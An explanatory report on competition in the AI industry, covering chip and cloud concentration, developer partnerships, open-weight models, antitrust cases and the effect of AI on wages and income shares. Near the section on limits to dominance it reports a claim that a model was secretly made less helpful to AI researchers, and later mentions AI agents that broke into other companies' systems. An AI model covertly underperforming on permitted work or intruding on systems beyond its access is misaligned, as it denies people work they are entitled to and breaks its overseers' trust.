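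Chip manufacture is the most concentrated of these markets. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms design, has a 72.5% share, which alone adds more than 5,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The market includes chips for phones and televisions, so this is not TSMC's share of AI chips. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), reporting on TrendForce's figures, said TSMC's advanced production lines were full partly because of orders for AI processors, including custom designs. A company that designs its own chip to avoid relying on Nvidia may still have to wait for the same factories. TSMC can charge high prices, but it has little reason to cut off customers because it doesn't sell AI products that compete with theirs.

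Nvidia had over 90% of the market for graphics processing units in 2023. Its newer share of about 60% is of all AI computing power, a broader category that can include chips Google makes for itself, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia has lost ground. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia was extending its dominance from training to inference.

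Amazon's share of the cloud market fell three percentage points in a year and Google's rose three, so the leaders are competing for each other's customers. But ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. The five companies in the table owned 63% of AI computing power at the start of 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. These estimates are rough, because most of the ranges for chip volumes in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and it compares chips by their specifications on paper. Still, cloud market shares probably understate how much computing power these companies control, because they also use their chips for their own AI.

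### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

Cloud companies have also bought stakes in the developers that rent their chips. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined the three largest such partnerships using internal documents the companies had to hand over. By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in it.

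Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and the second sum is more than Google had invested. FTC staff call this circular spending. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer spends it all on computing that costs a hypothetical $2.5 billion to supply, the investor has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a $4 billion stake. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could use the data centres itself or rent them to others.

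The contracts gave the investors more than a financial return. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three investors build AI themselves, so they were learning about a competitor's finances and methods.

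Other developers can also lose out. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time. FTC staff warned that a cloud company might favour its partner by limiting other developers' access to computing. They did not find that any company had done so or broken the law, and their evidence from the companies ended in September 2024.

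Regulators may treat a deal as a merger if it gives a company most of what it would get by buying another. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection and most of its team, and licensed its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this transfer of staff and know-how counted as a merger, but cleared it. In 2025, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. Amazon's deal with the start-up Adept and Google's with Character.AI were similar to the Inflection deal. All three start-ups remained legally separate companies, but a start-up without its leading researchers is unlikely to remain much of a competitor.

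### Search, phones and office software

A company can also reach customers by adding AI to products they already use, which economists call bundling. A rival then has to be better by enough to justify its full price. An office worker might think a rival assistant is worth $25 a month and the one included in their office software is worth $15. If the rival costs $20 a month and the included assistant costs nothing extra, the worker gains only $5 from the rival but $15 from the included one.

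Google is in the strongest position to bring AI to people through products they already use. Besanson reports that it has about 90% of the search market and that its Android system runs on about 72.5% of the world's phones. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, reach more than 2 billion people a month, while its separate Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Most people who see an AI Overview presumably didn't choose to use Google's AI.

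Microsoft's experience shows the limits of this advantage. Its office software has 450 million paid business users, but only 15 million, or about 3%, had a paid subscription to its Copilot assistant in early 2026. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% to 11.5% in the six months to January. Most businesses have to pay extra for Copilot, so this is a test of Microsoft's access to customers more than of including AI at no extra charge. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot even though it had no operating system or search engine behind it. Existing products probably help a company most when its AI costs nothing extra and users don't much care which model they get.

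### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, entered several parts of the AI industry in 2026 by buying other companies. In February it bought xAI, which develops the Grok models. Haranas notes that the purchase put SpaceX among the ten largest cloud companies for the first time. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, and renamed it Grok Build (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, DevOps.com, December 2026).

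Before the purchase, Cursor offered its users other companies' models, including Anthropic's, and competed with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. SpaceX now has a reason to steer Cursor's users towards Grok. Anthropic has more reason to give Cursor worse service, because Cursor's owner sells a competing model. In April, before the renaming, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code.

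The purchase could also increase competition. xAI had fewer business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, and a popular programming tool gives SpaceX a way to offer Grok to more businesses. If programmers can still choose other models in the tool, or can easily switch to another tool, SpaceX will have to make Grok good enough to keep them using it.

### Bargaining between the layers

Control of one layer of the AI industry is worth less when the companies in the next layer are powerful too. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in a single quarter, including $60.1 billion from large cloud companies that are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. The rest came from frontier developers and smaller, specialist cloud companies. The specialists don't build competing chips, but they rely on Nvidia's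 financial support. When Nvidia tightened its financing terms, the combined share of sales from frontier developers and specialists fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. If Nvidia makes its terms too strict for the specialists, it will depend more on the large cloud companies that want to replace its chips.

Among the large cloud companies, Google relies most on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that its own chips provide about three quarters of that. The other large cloud companies still rely mostly on Nvidia, so their custom chips are more useful for bargaining with Nvidia than for replacing its chips. Amazon is developing its chips with Anthropic's help. One cloud company told the FTC that it valued its partnership with a major AI developer partly because it kept the developer from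 training only on a competitor's chips.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also each offer models from several developers, including rivals, through their cloud services. Google's service includes Claude, which competes with its own Gemini. A cloud company that offered only its own models would risk losing customers who wanted a different one. Microsoft made Claude an option in its office assistant in March 2026 and invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, despite its large stake in OpenAI. Besanson sees this as a sign that competition and regulators' attention had restrained Microsoft, which had the means to favour OpenAI. Many businesses also use software that can send requests to any of several models, which makes it easier to leave a provider whose service gets worse.

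The terms between partners can also change quickly. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue it earned from running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. It stopped when they renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, though OpenAI may have gained from other terms of the deal.

Nobody yet knows whether chipmakers, data centre operators or model developers will keep most of the profit from AI. If customers pay $100 for an AI service that costs $40 to provide, excluding each layer's profit, these companies have $60 of profit to divide. If one company makes the chips and dozens run data centres and models, the chip company can take most of the $60, because the others undercut one another. If five companies make equally good chips but only two have the best models, those two developers can take most of it. The industry looks more like the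 first case today, but cheaper custom chips or a lasting lead in models could move it towards the second.

This bargaining is a good reason to doubt that one company will control the whole industry. It is less reassuring for newcomers, because a start-up without chips, data centres or an established product has little to bargain with. The large companies are also tied to one another. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, provides it with cloud computing and competes with it. Companies also don't know which layers of the industry will make the profit, which gives them another reason to buy into several. A firm that owns chips, data centres, models and applications will earn something whichever layer turns out to be profitable.

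## Rivals, open-weight models and competition law as limits on dominance

A company that owns chips, data centres and popular software still cannot charge monopoly prices if its customers have a good alternative, and at the end of 2026 they have several. The best argument that no company will monopolise AI is that the leading developers' models are very close in capability, and free models are a few months behind.

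### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, ending Anthropic's clear lead after about a week. By 17 November, the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

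The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a five-point lead is only a little over four months of progress. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The record passed from one developer to another five times between September 2024 and June 2026. It went from OpenAI to Google and back twice, and then to Anthropic. But OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records in that period, and some of the changes were too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June by less than one point, when Epoch's margin of error was about three points either way.

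Developers also lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead at writing software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work but thought it was poor at software engineering. A bank and a software company might therefore choose different suppliers.

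Customers can also split their work between models. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which "judge" models rate what other models do well and a "router" sends each question to the most suitable one. Simple questions would go to cheap models and legal questions to a model that specialises in law. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Quirke and colleagues admit that most people prefer one product that does everything, which makes it hard for specialist models to find customers.

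All this is good evidence against a monopoly at the end of 2026, but much weaker evidence against an oligopoly. A market split equally among three developers with equally good models would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,333, far above the threshold for high concentration.

### The falling price of a given capability

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, less than it charged for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 20% less than it charged for GPT-6 Astra. The identical prices could reflect competition, which tends to bring prices together, or an oligopoly, in which firms can match one another's prices without any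 agreement.

The price of a given level of capability is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI released in November, eleven weeks after Astra. Sol got about the same overall score for roughly 15% of the cost per task. This is one comparison of two models from one company, and most price cuts are probably smaller.

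Prices for leading models can also rise. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had the same overall score. But GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on programming tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. The price per token alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer is using market power.

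### How far open-weight models trail

Any cloud company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, which limits what a frontier developer can charge. Suppose a task is worth $50 to a customer if the frontier developer's model does it and $40 if an open-weight model does it, and running the open-weight model costs $2. The customer gains $38 by using the open-weight model, so the frontier developer can charge at most $12. If the open-weight model can't do the task, the developer can charge up to $50.

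How long a developer can charge the higher price depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made newer estimates by finding when a proprietary model on public sale first reached each open-weight model's score.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag | Source |
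|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

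In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months in general capability. The lag is now four months, equal to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so open-weight models have roughly kept pace without catching up.

The lag is probably longer than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Open-weight models may also do worse at real work than on tests. Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The proprietary models did better, though none reliably met Epoch's standards either.

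A four-month lag matters most to customers whose tasks have only just become possible. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which open-weight models greatly reduce the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If that continues, frontier developers can earn high margins only on the newest work, and only for a few months at a time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say investors fear that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity. Cloutier and colleagues think two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do much of the programming work behind Anthropic's growth.

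### Amazon, Mistral and Chinese models in American firms

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's December report *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo $0.10, Ergo is cheaper overall only when finding and fixing a failed task costs less than $4.50. That is plausible for sorting emails but much less so for changing a bank's payment software.

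Ergo makes it harder for model developers to charge high prices, but it doesn't make the industry less dependent on large companies. Amazon, the biggest seller of cloud computing, can profit from renting out the computers that run its free model. The French company Mistral released the weights of a more independent model, Large 4, in late October. That model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so most businesses that want to use it will still have to rent computing power.

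The best open-weight models are Chinese, and many American firms use them. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users and explained that the models are cheap, easy to customise and effective. They consider the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. The chairs want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

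The chairs' report is evidence that open-weight models are real competitors, because large companies chose them over American products. It also shows how politics could weaken that competition. By Raschka's figures, a customer who could use only American open-weight models would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The proposed bar covers only some customers, so it would affect the whole market less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

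### When a developer gains from openness

Open releases would limit dominance more dependably if developers had a lasting reason to make them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines developers' reasons for open release with a formal model of three companies over two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to a foundation model, and a "deployer" adapts it into an application. In the second period, a newcomer offers a rival model at a low price, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

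In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness here means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. It helps the incumbent because the deployer can adapt the model more cheaply and therefore uses it more, but it also hurts the incumbent because some of the published tools and information will make the newcomer's model easier to adapt later.

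The deployer meanwhile learns how to get good results from the incumbent's model, and this experience is of no use with another model. It stays with the incumbent if

k·Q₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is how much it used the first model, k is how much that experience reduces the cost of staying, and η₁ is how open the incumbent was. The incumbent then has three possible strategies. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Putting one set of the paper's example values into its formulas gives these results:

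| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period use | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Newcomer |
| Defend | 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent |

When experience matters little, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer, so it charges a high fee while it can and opens its model fully to encourage use. When experience matters more, the incumbent can keep the deployer by being less open. When it matters a great deal, the incumbent benefits from charging a low fee, because heavy use makes the deployer reluctant to leave even though the model is fairly open. Low prices and open releases can therefore be part of a plan to keep customers.

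A law requiring full openness could backfire in the third case, a result Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The incumbent would know it was going to lose the deployer, so it would have no reason to keep its fee low. In the example with k = 0.26, openness would rise from 1.41 to 1.50, but the fee would rise fivefold and first-period use would fall by 42%. Second-period use would rise by only 4%, and the total benefit to the companies and users would fall by about 3%.

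The trap is a useful warning, but it may be rare. With these example values, it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, out of a possible range of 0 to 0.267. In the Defend case, the same law would make people better off. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other AI models, as it partly does for companies that already use several. The model assumes that rival AI models are about equally capable and that a newcomer exists. It also covers only one customer relationship, so it cannot be used to predict who will dominate the market.

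### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI earn monopoly profits

A company with a secure monopoly should be very profitable, and neither of the two leading AI start-ups is. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which tells us little about competition. OpenAI reportedly had quarterly revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's November article *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

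Anthropic therefore lost about 3 cents for every dollar of revenue, and OpenAI lost about $1.09. The companies measure revenue and losses slightly differently, but accounting can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter, so a frontier developer can cover its costs. These figures are still far below monopoly profits.

AI developers' losses can be a sign of fierce competition, which keeps prices low and forces each developer to keep paying for new models. If competition alone explains the losses, they should continue until some firms leave the market or all of them spend less.

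Companies can also accept losses as an investment in later dominance, as some digital platforms of the early 2000s did. Suppose three developers each lose $10 billion a year for three years, and the winner then earns $20 billion a year for five. Ignoring interest, each spends $30 billion for a one-in-three chance of $100 billion, which is worth about $33 billion. Together they spend $90 billion, nearly the whole prize. Companies can therefore compete intensely to become the monopolist, and investors as a group may gain little, but customers still end up with a monopolist.

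The two explanations fit the same accounts, and both may be partly true. Prices and market entry after a rival leaves would be better evidence. If the remaining developers raise prices and new firms don't enter, the early losses were a way to gain market power. The likely aftermath also matters in US law. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that low prices are illegal "predatory pricing" only if they are below cost and the company has a good prospect of recovering its losses later. Models improve so quickly that this second condition would be hard to prove in AI.

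Anthropic's filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company needs enormous growth to meet these commitments and could be in serious trouble if rivals or open-weight models keep prices low. It mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that much of the money goes to its suppliers. Nvidia's data-centre business has taken in about four times as much in a single quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI did together. Losses at the developers therefore don't show that the chip and cloud companies lack market power.

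### How these limits could weaken

Developers can stop releasing their weights. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025, but in 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. OpenAI has released some open-weight models but kept its best ones proprietary. Other companies have moved towards openness. Mozilla reported that a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon released Ergo a few months later. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but it becomes outdated. At the current pace, a model four months behind the best models today will be sixteen months behind in a year if no better one replaces it.

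A dominant company can also buy a rival before the rival becomes a serious competitor, and may be willing to pay more than the rival is worth on its own. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year, but would earn only $3 billion if a newcomer entered and also earned $3 billion. Keeping the newcomer out is worth $7 billion a year to the monopolist, more than the $3 billion the newcomer would earn by entering, so both gain from a deal at any price in between. But the monopolist would have to repeat this with every serious newcomer, and it cannot buy every copy of an open-weight model.

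Undoing such a purchase years later is difficult. The FTC asked a court to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that the company still had a monopoly; TikTok had become a strong competitor. The ruling fits the argument that technology markets correct themselves, but it also means that an authority may have to act before it can be sure that a purchase is harmful.

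Purchases of application companies are harder to judge than purchases of rival developers. Xu and colleagues find that a merger between a developer and a deployer can benefit users by removing the fee between the two companies, but can harm users if the application then has to use its owner's model when another would be cheaper to adapt. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor could help or harm users for the same reasons.

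Finally, a developer can keep its strongest models from the public or from competitors. Anthropic still limits Claude Mythos to approved organisations and sells the same underlying model, with more safeguards, to everyone else as Claude Fable. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a commentary on an earlier version, accuses Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder competitors. According to the commentary, Anthropic at first secretly made Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people researching language models. After complaints, it began telling users when it did this but kept the restriction.

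Safety may have been a sincere motive for the restriction, since AI that speeds up AI research carries its own risks, but the restriction would still help Anthropic stay ahead. Published scores and prices also leave out models that a company uses only internally, so the gap between competitors could be larger than it looks from outside.

### What competition authorities have done

The US court case with the clearest consequences for AI was about search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The ban on exclusive deals makes it harder for Google to shut rival chatbots out of phones and browsers.

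Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, and allowed it to keep paying for prominent placement as long as the deals are not exclusive. He held back partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The Department of Justice had also considered making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025.

The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so it could not review their partnership as a merger. It also dropped its review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection after EU member states withdrew their requests for one. It has been more active on access to customers and content. In December 2025, it opened investigations into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp and into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products. That month,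 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its WhatsApp restrictions while the authority investigated.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how the company behaves. The decision covers the AI-written answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant.

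These authorities have mostly tried to keep sales channels open and have let the partnerships between cloud companies and developers stand. None of these cases was about market power in foundation models themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, but that investigation would concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, not competition.

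Competition cases also move slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The Department of Justice sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and Mehta's order on remedies came almost five years after the lawsuit was filed. An order about a particular model would be out of date long before it took effect. Rules about access to phones, browsers and messaging apps can remain useful for longer, because they help whichever developer has the next good model. But they would do little to limit a company that became dominant simply by having the best model.

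## How dominance in AI could become dominance over the economy

A company could overcome all these limits, monopolise AI and still be a small part of the economy, as most monopolists are. For AI companies to dominate the economy, AI has to take over much of the work that people now get paid for, and the companies that sell it have to keep much of the money this saves. AI can create value in other ways, such as helping to discover drugs, but wages are the largest pool of money it could draw on.

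### What a monopolist could keep

Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners of capital $40. AI then takes over half of the work, and employers pay $3 for that work instead of $30 in wages. For simplicity, assume that the economy produces as much as before and the displaced workers don't find new jobs.

If many companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes its price down to about $3. Buyers save $27, or 27% of the economy's income. The businesses that use AI get these savings first, but if they compete with one another, they have to pass most of them on to customers through lower prices. A monopolist could instead charge $29, just below the $30 in wages that employers would otherwise pay. It would make a $26 profit, and buyers would save $1.

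That is a very large profit for one company. Overall US corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in 2026, according to figures from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, summarised in Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

More generally, the share of national income that AI companies keep as profit is

profit share = w × a × s × k

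where w is workers' share of income (60% in the example), a is the part of their work that AI takes over (50%), s is the saving on that work (90%) and k is the part of the saving that the sellers of AI keep. Because the four numbers multiply, a single low one is enough to keep the AI industry small. If AI took over only a tenth of the work, even a monopolist could earn at most 5.4% of national income. If AI took over half the work but its sellers kept only a tenth of the savings, they would earn 2.7%.

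The maximum also falls if displaced workers find other jobs. If they produced another $30 worth of goods and services, total income would be $130, and the $27 would be about 21% of it.

### How many competitors it takes to lower the price

Economists have a standard rule for how the price falls as the number of sellers grows. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, applies it to AI. For m identical firms,

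(p − c)/p = 1/(mε)

where p is the price, c is the marginal cost and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, the rule gives these prices:

| Number of equal firms | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Margin, as a share of the price | Price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 25% | 1.33 |
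| 3 | 3,333 | 17% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 25 | 400 | 2% | 1.02 |

Going from one firm to four cuts the price by 43%, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it by only 3%. A market with three or four equal firms counts as highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines, but by this rule those firms would pass most of the savings from AI on to buyers.

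The monopolist in the table charges twice its cost, while the one in the earlier example charged almost ten times its cost. The difference comes from how buyers respond to price. In the example, employers needed a fixed amount of work and would pay anything up to the wage. With an elasticity of 2, a lower price increases sales so much that the monopolist earns more by charging far less than the wage. If the elasticity is 1 or lower, a monopolist gains by raising its price until AI costs nearly as much as human workers. Nobody knows the elasticity for AI that can replace whole jobs. Nayebi uses 1, the middle of a range from a UK government assessment. At that elasticity, two firms could charge twice their cost, and four firms could charge a third more than their cost.

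The rule assumes that each firm decides how much to sell and that the firms don't collude. If they sell identical products and compete on price, two may be enough to start a price war. Training costs can have the opposite effect. If four firms equally share a market with $200 billion in revenue at a margin of 12.5%, each has $6.25 billion left for training, which is less than the $10 billion a new model might cost. Some firms would have to leave, and the price would rise.

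Nayebi uses the rule to work out how productive AI must become before a government can use income from it to fund payments worth 11% of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. A monopoly makes this easier because it has larger profits to tax, but most of that advantage disappears once there are even a few firms. Nayebi stresses that this is not an argument for monopoly, because the comparison doesn't rank the outcomes by how well off people would be and leaves out gains to consumers, innovation, workers' bargaining power and democratic accountability.

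The paper's estimates of how good AI must become are less useful. In the central estimate, AI must reach 5.6 times today's productivity on tasks that machines can do. This assumes that 60% of AI income goes on costs and that the government collects 14.5% of the rest, or 5.8% of all AI income. To raise 11% of GDP that way, AI income would have to be about 190% of GDP, which is impossible. The result about small oligopolies doesn't depend on this estimate, because it follows from the markup rule.

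### Low wages and high prices

Monopoly pricing matters most to people who have lost their income from work. The Clark Center's *Is AI Different?*, a report on a conference of economists, describes one participant's scenario in which AI makes almost everything much cheaper to produce and demand for labour collapses. If prices fall too, the result may not be too painful, because people can work less and still afford as much as before. If monopolists keep prices high, people lose their wages without getting cheaper goods.

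In the $100 economy, workers' combined income falls from $60 to $30. With competition, the goods that used to cost $100 cost $73, so $30 buys what $41 did before, and workers lose nearly a third of their purchasing power. With a monopoly, prices hardly fall and workers lose about half. Competition therefore reduces workers' losses but doesn't eliminate them, at least while AI does only half of the work.

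The Clark Center calls the scenario extreme. The scenario doesn't depend on which layer of the AI industry gains market power, because a monopoly in any layer could keep prices high.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI will shift income from workers to those who control the AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first and then to automate more senior jobs as AI improves. A company that held back from automating would lose business to rivals with lower costs. Money would also buy results more directly than it does now. Investors today have to find talented people and persuade them to join, but in the future anyone who could pay for the computing could run many copies of an AI researcher.

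"The Intelligence Curse", by Drago and Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to raise living standards less than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to pay for schools, because it doesn't depend on taxing educated workers. Drago and Laine think AI would similarly give governments and employers everywhere less reason to invest in people. They call AI developers "the new rentiers", because everyone who needed AI would have to pay them. They also expect developers to move into other industries. For example, if law firms wouldn't pay $29 for AI that does $30 worth of work, a developer could open its own law firm.

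Drago and Laine propose tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies as a sign of whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to depend on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil, their finances would resemble those of an oil state. Norway has avoided the curse and has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person, but it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil.

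The argument is more convincing about workers than about AI developers. Oil exporters earn so much because they sell oil for far more than it costs to extract. AI developers would also have to keep their prices well above cost, which is difficult when open-weight models are only a few months behind. If AI stays cheap, employers might replace workers with it, and most of the savings would go to the employers, their customers and the owners of whatever is still scarce. Drago and Laine themselves expect landlords and energy companies to do very well. Workers could therefore lose most of their income without any AI company dominating the economy.

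### Full automation and the income of owners

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses the theory of economic growth to reach a similar conclusion about workers. By capital they mean everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. They argue that in the past, as capital accumulated, each extra unit earned less than the last, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Workers, meanwhile, earned more because they had better equipment.

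Suppose the amount of capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same. If the return on each unit of capital falls by 60%, owners' total income falls by 20%. If the return falls by only 20%, their total income rises by 60%. Trammell and Patel think that economies have so far behaved like the first case, and they cite a review of 77 studies that supports this for the United States. Once AI and robots can do all the work, the economy would behave like the second case, because new machines would no longer need people to run them. Owners' share of income, historically 20 to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%. Trammell and Patel accept that workers' share could rise instead if people remain necessary for some important goods and services.

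Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that owners' share will rise, but not that it will approach 100%. That would happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. The second condition is hard to meet because AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If the hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, investing in it is worthwhile only if it earns 33% a year. If returns fall below that, capital stops accumulating, and owners' share might settle at 60, 70 or 80%.

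This is a strong objection to the idea that workers' share will fall to zero, but it matters less for the prediction about AI companies. If owners received 70% of income, workers would receive 30%, half their share in the $100 economy, and companies could still become very powerful.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that workers could end up paying for it. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the tax takes 50% of returns, investments have to earn 10% before tax. Fewer projects would earn that much, so companies would buy less equipment and wages would fall. This would do real harm for as long as most people lived on wages.

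The technology analyst Ben Thompson has a different objection, which Slashdot summarises in *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI can do everything while property law stays the same. If Thompson is right, today's shareholdings may be a poor guide to who would benefit.

### Few owners or few companies

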